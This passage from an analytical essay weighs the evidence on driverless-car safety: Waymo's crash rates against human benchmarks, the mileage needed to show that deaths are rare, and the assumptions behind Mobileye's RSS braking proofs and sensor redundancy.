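Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Seven more Waymo crashes had injuries of unknown severity or none, and counting all seven as injury crashes would shrink that reduction to 72%.

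The result depends on the researchers' judgement of short and often vague descriptions. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in other parts of the reports, and found them for 16% of the crashes they had coded "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses". Those shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted, although they suggest that their count was, if anything, too hard on the driverless cars. Scaling up Waymo's crashes in the same proportion would lower the estimated reduction in crash rate only from 68% to about 64%.

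The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury rate there was 84% below the human benchmark.

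The San Francisco comparison shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. The IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city itself. It puts the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.7, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure is probably too low for the streets where Waymo's cars drove, but Waymo's relies on a reweighting method that its own researchers helped to develop. Even against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo had about three quarters fewer injury crashes.

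### Sober drivers, empty cars and faster roads

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Some readers will think a machine should instead face the harder test of matching a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and warn that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than humans do. Police can record how many crashes involve drunk drivers, but calculating a crash rate for sober drivers also requires knowing how many miles they drive in each city, which nobody does. Waymo therefore compares its software with a sober, attentive driver only in other research, and it uses separate criteria to decide whether new software is safe enough to release.

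Automated cars can also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the California commission by then, too few to reveal much about serious crashes. Waymo argues that no public source yet provides crashes and mileage for ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

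Empty cars make the injury figures look better because fewer people are present to be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect for automated driving systems (ADS) generally. Among crashes of similar reportability, 28% of those involving a driverless car caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars carrying passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

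That is a large share, but it concerns how severe crashes are, and Waymo also crashes less often. An airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in a Waymo car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark. Having fewer people in harm's way is arguably a benefit too, unless empty cars add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's current injury rate, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each human mile before injury crashes increased. However, robotaxi trips that replace a train journey or a walk add car crashes without removing any.

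The comparison is weakest on road type. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, but only 8% of the human drivers' crashes did. Even with freeways excluded, about a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45, and none of Waymo's did. Crashes on fast roads tend to be worse, so this mismatch could exaggerate Waymo's advantage in severe crashes. Waymo's reweighting by map cell corrects part of the mismatch, but a single cell can contain both a quiet street and a fast main road. The evidence is therefore strong for the mapped city streets where Waymo operates and much weaker elsewhere.

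### What outsiders can check

Waymo responds to doubts about its authorship by publishing the data. Anyone can download the federal report number of each crash with the outcomes Waymo assigned to it, the miles driven in each city, and the mileage by map cell needed to repeat the reweighting. The company also logs changes to its methods. For example, Waymo (2025) reported in its September release notes that it had excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from the comparisons because it had driven too few miles there.

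Researchers also have an agreed standard for judging such studies, the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. It covers good practice for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers after the vehicles have been on the road. Under the checklist, researchers should make the human and automated data as comparable as possible, and in particular account for differences in crash reporting.

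The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system drives a million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

Waymo has published an assessment of its own research against the checklist, which is on its way to becoming an international standard. A shared checklist makes it harder for researchers to choose a method because it gives a flattering answer. But Waymo researchers helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS, so the company has some connection to its main independent examiner.

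Outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage. Even the IIHS took its figure of 50 million miles from the company. An error large enough to matter seems unlikely, because Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if it had driven fewer than 50 million miles instead of 271 million.

Companies also write the crash descriptions, and these are less reliable. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the data fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. In 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, the description didn't mention it, and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police. Companies sometimes leave out more. Cruise, a former rival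 of Waymo, reached a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

A more basic problem is that other operators do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues found 50 Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 41 of them with no human driver in the car, but they could not say whether that was many or few. The company that volunteers its mileage may well be the one with the best record, so Waymo's figures are poor evidence about driverless cars in general.

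Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across oncoming traffic each make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. The ratio was similar without Waymo's crashes, though with a wide uncertainty interval. But a fleet could do well on these comparisons and still crash far too often.

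In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the data system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Reading every crash description by hand will soon take too long. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate miles driven with a human supervisor from miles driven without one.

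## Can driving records show that rare disasters are rare enough?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, but much weaker evidence about deaths. In 2013 Americans drove about 92 million miles for every person killed on the road, so even a fairly dangerous fleet could cover tens of millions of miles before anyone died. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based much of their case for formal rules on this problem.

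### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, independent of the other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). After n miles without one, a tester can rule out any p that would have given this record less than a 5% chance. The cutoff is e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 2.996, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

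Driving 3 million miles without a death shows only that the death rate is below one per million miles, which is about 92 times the human rate. To show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million.

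A real fleet will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and to show that the rate is 20% better than that of human drivers. They answered each question for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures allowed) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
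| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the fleet has an 80% chance of passing the test. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles as the distance for deaths, but a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of showing it over that distance. For a 5% improvement, their figure is 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous".

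These distances are long partly because the improvements are small. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a better than 80% chance of showing within about 580 million miles that it was safer.

Because test driving before release could not show whether disasters were rare enough, Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot schemes and regulations that adapt as evidence comes in. Something like this has happened with Waymo, which drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026 while running a taxi service. That is over eight times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet.

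### The thirty-billion-mile argument

The Mobileye researchers state the same difficulty as a lemma. Suppose a system fails with probability p per trial, where p is below 0.1, and is tested 1/p times. Because 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) for such values, the chance of seeing no failure is at least e^(−2), or about 13.5%, and is close to 37% when p is very small. The system will therefore quite often pass a test that requires a clean record, and the result will be the same as for a system that never fails.

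The lemma is correct, but it shows only that 1/p trials are too few. By the rule of three, 3/p trials are enough for 95% confidence. The researchers' stronger claim, that statistical validation is infeasible, depends on how small p has to be.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. It assumes that society will accept driverless cars only if they are a thousand times safer, with a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, one fatal accident would be expected every 30 billion miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take three times that distance, 90 billion miles, without a fatal accident.

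The starting figure of one death per million hours looks too high. At 30 miles per hour, it equals 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times RAND's figure. The target is therefore about 330 times lower than the human rate, not 1,000 times lower. If every vehicle in America met it, about 100 people would die on the roads each year, compared with 32,719 in 2013.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain in a footnote that they took inspiration for the 10⁻⁹ figure from the fatality rate of airbags and from aviation standards. They describe it as the probability that a wing will spontaneously detach from an aircraft in mid-air. This seems a poor model for driving, because a driverless car replaces a human driver, while a new aircraft wing doesn't replace anything nearly as dangerous. Human drivers kill 30,000 people a year in the United States. A regulator who insisted on the wing standard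 would have to reject a car ten times safer than human drivers.

The researchers cite no evidence about public attitudes for their assumption that people tolerate fewer deaths from machines than from each other, though they may well be right. A very low limit is easier to defend for deaths caused by the car's own bad decisions, and at one point they describe the target that way. But the human rate they start from covers all fatal accidents, so the thousandfold comparison mixes deaths caused by the driver's decisions with deaths from any cause on the road.

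### What Waymo's record shows about deaths

Driving records now contain enough data to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on serious injuries. By December 2025, the cars had been in 3 serious-injury crashes, while the human benchmark predicted 38. If they were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of 3 or fewer such crashes would be below one in a trillion. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the chance would be below one in 100,000.

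At RAND's death rate for the average human driver, we would expect about 3 deaths over the 271.3 million miles driven to June 2026. A fleet with that same rate would still have no deaths 5% of the time, at most one 21% of the time, and at most two 43% of the time.

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others, according to Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park in Tempe, Arizona, according to the company's crash report to NHTSA. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and he died in hospital (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026). In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas struck a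 pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour (Alvarez, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, 2026).

Waymo's crash rates count crashes regardless of fault, so a comparison using the same method should include all three deaths. A fleet with three deaths would need to have driven about 710 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below RAND's figure.

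Critics can also read too much into so few deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo's death rate was higher. But a fleet of average drivers would have two or more deaths over that distance about 47% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while a death in a pile-up would count against every fleet with a car in it. Raifman agrees that Waymo has driven too few miles for clear conclusions, and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told Zipper the same about fatal crashes.

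Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, has long made this point. His earlier *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* used the rule of three to estimate that about 300 million miles without a death would be needed. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that covering that distance would take about 20 years. Waymo has covered most of it much sooner, but there have been deaths. According to Zipper, Koopman has more recently estimated that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles. We would expect about 22 deaths with human drivers over that distance, so 13 or fewer with robotaxis would be good evidence of an improvement. In the meantime, Koopman expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, because society will demand it.

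### More frequent outcomes as stand-ins

Because deaths are rare, researchers often measure something more common and infer the death rate from it. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles. That is roughly twenty times the death rate RAND uses, so evidence about serious crashes accumulates much faster. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on Waymo's serious-injury rate, which it puts at about a tenth of the rate for human drivers.

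To draw a conclusion about deaths from this, we have to assume that robotaxis' serious crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers'. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to a similar inference, from near-accidents to accidents, because they think the relation probably fails in the difficult, rare cases. The assumption about deaths could fail if robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, a possibility that Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, raised with Zipper.

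Waymo replies that it requires seat belts and that its design addresses other leading causes of fatal crashes, including speeding, drunk driving and distraction. It also counts deaths together with serious injuries, so a fleet would not look safe just because its crashes killed people instead of injuring them.

A 95% reduction in serious crashes does not necessarily mean a 95% reduction in deaths, however. By Waymo's definition, the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be two of the three serious crashes in its record. Among human drivers, probably fewer than one in ten serious crashes is fatal, judging by how much higher the benchmark rate of serious crashes is than RAND's death rate. Three crashes are too few to show that robotaxi crashes are deadlier, and other road users set off both of the fatal ones.

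### Simulation

A company can also drive billions of miles in a simulator, but the Mobileye researchers argue that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly. They then write a new version that, once in 100 million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator can fail to reproduce these crashes because the old version never behaved this way, so nobody had reason to model how people would react.

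They are equally doubtful about testing a car on a long list of scenarios. Engineers may end up tuning the software to the list, and a car that passes may still fail in situations that differ only slightly.

One reply is to test the software on real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people die from. But these tests cannot reveal kinds of mistake that human drivers don't make, and there seem to be many of those. Liu estimates that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or need help are routine for human drivers. For example, Waymo's cars have driven into floodwater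 and through an active crime scene where police had their guns drawn.

Mobileye clearly trusts simulators more than it did in 2017, since it now trains its driving policy in them. But training a policy in a simulator depends much less on the simulator's accuracy than certifying one does, because a later check can still reveal errors the simulator introduced.

### Near misses and disengagements

Companies that test with a safety driver can count disengagements, times when the driver takes over because the car was about to do something dangerous. These are far more common than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company can keep the number low by testing on quiet roads. They also doubt that near-accidents predict the rare, difficult accidents.

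Researchers can partly correct for the choice of roads by comparing cars on similar streets, as they do for crash rates. The other objection is harder to answer, but it applies to using near misses to estimate a death rate. Near misses are still useful for finding particular dangers. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles got past it safely over the next two minutes or so. A fifth collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Engineers could have learned of the hazard from any of the first four. Waymo's injury rate doesn't include even the fifth vehicle's crash, because nothing touched the Waymo.

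Once the safety driver is gone, there are no disengagements to count. The nearest substitute is a record of how often remote staff step in, but Zipper reports that the full extent of these interventions across the industry is unknown.

### When a whole fleet fails at once

The rule of three and the Mobileye lemma both assume independent trials, but miles driven by cars that share software are not fully independent. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and blocked major junctions. In April 2026, cars from Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

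Self-driving cars in a fleet could all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, which human drivers rarely do. The natural trial for such a failure is a day of operation, not a mile. After 1,000 days without a city-wide disaster, the rule of three puts the daily chance below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows about one a year. A larger fleet adds miles but not days, and would make any disaster larger. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles are therefore much weaker evidence against this kind of event than against ordinary crashes.

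### Whether old miles vouch for new software

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software, but future passengers will ride with a version that isn't in that record. Liu doubts it makes sense to compare a record spanning versions 1.0 to 3.0 with that of human drivers. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight. Overseers of AI agents have the same problem whenever a developer replaces the underlying model.

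Waymo combines the miles because smaller subsets would contain too few crashes to compare, and because recent versions account for most of the driving. It notes that researchers routinely group several manufacturers' emergency braking systems similarly. These are good reasons to accept the record as an account of what Waymo's cars have done so far, though the company judges new releases by separate criteria.

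Resetting the mileage count to zero after every major update would discard too much evidence. A company that drove 15 million miles a month and made a major update every month could never show that its death rate was below about 18 times the human rate, however safe its cars were.

Insurers need something in between, because they have to set a price for each new version. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk and gives every version and every city its own effect on the crash rate. The model then estimates each rate by blending its own record with the overall average. In a simplified case with cities alone, the weight on a city's own record is

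Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1),

where N is the number of crashes there and τ measures how much cities typically differ, on a logarithmic scale. The same algebra works for software versions. If τ is 0.5, a version with 4 crashes gets a weight of one half, and a version with 36 gets 90%. A version with a single fatal crash gets only 20%, so nearly everything we believe about its death rate comes from older versions.

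The result therefore depends heavily on τ. Jang first used a common default that allowed large differences, but the predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a tighter assumption. The model also assumes that the effects follow a bell curve. With τ at 0.5, a version ten times worse than average would turn up about once in 500,000 releases. Nobody has observed nearly that many releases, and a single bad line of code could make very bad versions more common than a bell curve predicts.

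We can avoid the bell curve by applying the rule of three to releases instead of miles. After 60 releases without a disastrous one, the chance that the next is disastrous is below about 5%. That is a modest assurance, and for a pooled record to provide even this much, several things must be true:

- The new version comes out of the same development and testing process as the old ones, and changes about as much.
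- The earlier versions really were sound, and did not contain serious faults that luck kept out of the record.
- The new version will drive in the same conditions, which fails if, say, it is the first to use freeways.

The first of these is the hardest for outsiders to judge. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested a flawed update might be responsible, and Waymo declined to address her suggestion directly when Zipper asked.

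Monitoring after release can make up for some of this uncertainty. Waymo drives at least 3.5 million miles a week. At that pace, a version ten times as dangerous as human drivers would cause a death about every two and a half weeks and about seven serious crashes a week. The fleet had three serious crashes in its first 271 million miles, so engineers could spot such a version within days and withdraw it. A version as dangerous as the average human driver would cause a serious crash about every ten days, so it would take longer to notice.

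## Does a proof about a model of the road hold on the road?

A proof can be made without hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but its guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. RSS guarantees that a car will not run into the one ahead if both cars brake within stated limits, the rear car reacts on time, nobody reverses, and the sensors report the gap and speeds correctly. Mathematics cannot establish that any of these conditions hold. People who prefer driving records doubt that they hold often enough on real roads for the guarantee to be of much use.

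*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines these assumptions in the most detail. It reports on a joint project to check RSS from outside, with the aim of improving it. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the research and employed Weast. Koopman does not favour mileage evidence either, since he also doubts that the miles Waymo drove with its old software show that its new software is safe.

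### Brakes, tyres and slopes

In the earlier example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car needs a gap of about 43 metres, assuming it can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the front car brakes at no more than 8. Suppose the rear car can manage only 2. After its response time, it now needs 115.6 metres to stop instead of 57.8, so the minimum gap grows to about 101 metres. If the car still calculates its gap using the old braking figure, it will keep 43 metres. When the front car brakes at 8, the rear car will react on time, brake as hard as it can, and still hit the front car, which has already stopped, at about 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour).

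The danger arises because the front car can brake harder than the rear car. If the front car could also brake at only 2, it would take 100 metres to stop, and a gap of 26 metres would be enough.

A slippery hill can easily reduce a car's braking this much. On a flat road, friction limits braking to μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. On a downhill slope at angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards, so the limit becomes

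g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

If μ is 0.3, the car can brake at 2.9 m/s² on the flat but at less than 2 m/s² down a slope of one in ten. If μ falls to 0.1 on the same slope, the car cannot slow down, so no gap is long enough to guarantee that it will stop.

Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres use the same friction to turn the car and to slow it. Taking a bend with a radius of 80 metres at 20 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If the tyres can provide a total of 7 metres per second squared, only √(7² − 5²), or about 4.9 metres per second squared, remains for braking.

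Koopman and colleagues list many other things that could weaken the rear car's braking, including overheating, a splash from a puddle, cold tyres and worn tread. The front car may also brake harder than the proof allows, perhaps because its owner has fitted better brakes or grippier tyres. The friction coefficient μ is above 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot limit the front car's braking without also restricting the tyres people may fit.

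The road surface can also change while a car is braking. A weather service may know the average conditions over a kilometre of road, but the car's stopping distance depends on the few patches its tyres touch. In one of the paper's examples, the front car brakes on tracks cleared of snow by traffic, while the car behind is slightly to one side, on ice. If the rear car starts with the correct 43-metre gap and brakes at 4 m/s², but manages only 1 m/s² over the last 20 metres, it will hit the front car at about 11 m/s despite following every RSS rule.

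A boulder may fall in front of the leading car and stop it faster than any brakes could, or a lorry may spill its load across the road. RSS treats some events like these as nobody's fault, which may be fair, but they still invalidate the guarantee that the cars will not collide.

### A gap in the distance formula

The 2017 distance formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough to rule out a collision only if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this condition in their proof but don't state it with the formula, so an engineer who copies the formula could easily miss it. Hasuo later listed it among the assumptions and called it crucial.

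If the rear car has better brakes, it may catch up with the front car while both are still moving. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second approaches a lorry at 20. The car's response time is 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 8, while the lorry brakes at only 3. The 2017 formula gives a minimum gap of about 11 metres, because the lorry travels so far before it stops. With that gap, the car's calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's, but the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

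Koopman and colleagues therefore calculate the gap at the moment when the two speeds are equal. During the response time the car gains 5.75 metres on the lorry and ends up 13 metres per second faster. It then loses speed more quickly than the lorry by 5 metres per second every second, so it takes 2.6 seconds to match the lorry's speed and gains another 16.9 metres in the meantime. The safe gap is therefore about 23 metres. In the notation of the original formula, it is

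(v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a + b_max)·ρ² + u²/(2·(b_min − b_max)),

where u = v_r − v_f + (a + b_max)·ρ is the difference in speed at the end of the response time. When the rear car is faster at that point and brakes harder than the front car, it must keep whichever gap is larger, this one or the original.

The case lies outside the original theorem, so it doesn't refute the theorem. The case also rarely matters when a car assumes that every vehicle ahead can brake hard. In this example, a car that allowed for a lorry braking at 8 m/s² would keep a gap of more than 50 metres. The danger arises when engineers try to shorten the gap by using what they know about a particular vehicle or road.

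### The cost of assuming the worst

Engineers could keep the proof valid on the road by assuming the worst plausible value for every quantity. Koopman and colleagues conclude that this may greatly reduce permissiveness, the amount of useful behaviour a safety rule still allows. They calculate that at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), a car on ice behind a car on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre. If the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the front car at 8, the same formula requires only about 32 metres. Increasing the gaps from 32 metres to 500 would cut a lane's capacity from about 2,400 cars an hour to fewer than 180.

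Even very large gaps may not be enough. In the paper's most extreme example, two cars cross a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The first slides down one side and partway up the other. The second, a long way behind, starts down on dry pavement, then reaches the ice and cannot stop. The first car slides backwards, and they collide at the bottom. Cars and even trucks occasionally slide backwards down icy hills, and the proof doesn't cover this possibility if engineers leave it out of the model.

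One commenter on David Manheim's 2024 post about provably safe cars expected the same trade-off when a simple checker controls what a complex driving system may do: engineers would either restrict the car until it could no longer drive well, or fail to prove that the allowed actions were safe. This is too pessimistic for following another car on a dry, flat road, where a gap of 30 or 40 metres is usable. The prediction is much more plausible for a single rule that has to cover every road and season.

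Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive, into small parts called "micro-ODDs". Each has its own proof and its own limits on braking, friction and other factors. One might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover any hill with patches of ice. The car switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change, and falls back on defensive behaviour, such as stopping, if it is outside them all.

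Choosing the right micro-ODD is then the difficulty. The car would choose using probabilities based on what it has detected and what usually happens. For example, it might switch to the icy rules before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow right down when a ball rolls into the street because a child often follows. The researchers left the mathematics of these transitions for later work.

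They considered putting probabilities directly into the distance formula but thought this would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They also objected that calling a value the "worst case" when it holds only most of the time "simply buries the problem". Their own scheme seems better because it makes the uncertain step explicit. But a car that reaches unexpected ice at 25 metres per second cannot instantly create the gap that the rules for ice require. It has to switch to those rules before it reaches the ice, and if it switches whenever ice is possible, it loses much of the permissiveness that the scheme was meant to recover.

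### How RSS relies on statistics for sensing

The braking proof takes the gap and the two speeds as given, but a real car must measure them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the sensing system to make a dangerous mistake less than once in a billion hours, and they argue for this statistically rather than trying to prove that the measurements are correct.

The system can make two kinds of mistake: a miss, where it judges a dangerous situation to be safe, and a ghost, where it judges a safe situation to be dangerous. A ghost may make the car brake hard in front of another vehicle for no reason. Testing one system directly to the required standard would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving, about as much as 3.3 million Americans drive in a year.

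The researchers propose building three systems instead, each with a different technology, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car follows the majority, so it is wrong only if at least two systems are wrong together. Suppose that in any hour each system has a chance p of a miss and the same chance of a ghost, and that the systems fail independently. Any two systems then both miss with probability p². There are three pairs, so the chance that the majority misses is at most 3p². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the total chance of a wrong majority is at most 6p².

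To keep 6p² below one in a billion, p must be below about 1.3 in 100,000, or one miss and one ghost in every 77,000 hours. This reduces the data the researchers need from about 10⁹ hours to about 10⁵. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that p is this low takes about 230,000 hours without a mistake, which a company could realistically record.

Everything depends on the multiplication. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one dangerous situation in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. But suppose half of each system's misses happen in a particular kind of bad weather, which accounts for 1% of the dangerous situations. Each system then misses one situation in 20 in that weather, and about one in 2,000 otherwise. Even if the failures are independent within each kind of weather, the chance that both miss is

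0.01 × (1/20)² + 0.99 × (1/1,980)²,

or about one in 40,000. That is 25 times higher than the simple multiplication suggests, although each system's own failure rate is still one in 1,000. If the two systems always failed together, the second would be no help at all.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some correlation by assuming that two systems fail together at most c times as often as independent systems would, which changes the bound to 6cp². In the weather example, c is about 25. If engineers knew this, they could compensate by making each system five times more reliable, which would take about five times as much data to demonstrate.

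However, c is very hard to measure. Suppose a company runs all the systems for 230,000 hours and none of them makes a mistake. By the rule of three, the chance that two systems fail together is below 1.3 in 100,000 per hour. But the test puts the same limit on each system's own failure rate, so the company could get this result whether the failures were independent or the systems always failed together. To show directly that joint failures are as rare as one in a billion hours, it would need billions of hours of data, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

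The case for independence therefore has to come from engineering. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss objects and lidar to detect objects that aren't there, and they count these two kinds of error separately. They add that a car will tend to drive slowly when fog degrades a sensor, which makes a sudden stop less dangerous.

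These are good reasons to expect fewer joint failures, but they mainly concern the sensors' physics. The systems could still share a cause of failure in their software. For example, if the engineers never labelled a certain kind of trailer in their training data, both the camera and lidar systems may misjudge it in clear weather.

Mobileye still relies on redundancy. Its *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, each of which builds a complete model of the car's surroundings. Majority voting doesn't suit some questions, such as exactly where the lane is, so the company has also developed Primary-Guardian-Fallback fusion. One system estimates the answer, a second checks whether the estimate is valid, and a third provides a replacement if it isn't. Mobileye states that if each system fails with a probability of at most ε, the combined probability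 of error is of order ε², again provided that the failures are independent.

Mobileye has much more data than it did in 2017, and says it can test perception on data its driver-assistance systems gathered over billions of miles. This data helps measure how often the camera system fails. It is probably less useful for studying joint failures, because most cars with driver assistance don't carry lidar.

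Newer driving software may also make the check harder to apply. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving plan. Many of these still produce a structured description of the scene, which an RSS check could use. But the survey's list of open problems includes how to assure safety while the car is driving and how to account for uncertainty in planning.

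### IEEE 2846 and the choice of values

An RSS car's behaviour depends heavily on its assumptions, so somebody has to decide which ones are acceptable. IEEE, an international engineering association, published a standard on this, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. An overview from IEEE (2022) describes seven common situations, such as following another vehicle, passing a pedestrian and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each one, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model must put limits on. For example, a model for following a vehicle must include a limit on how hard that vehicle may brake.

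The standard requires cars to allow for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Under this definition, statistics help engineers decide what a proof may assume. To exclude braking above 8 metres per second squared, for example, they need some idea of how often drivers brake that hard.

IEEE 2846 names the limits but doesn't give their values. The overview identified only two such assumptions in regulation at the time. Germany allowed an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would raise the 43-metre gap to 48 metres. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping treated any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

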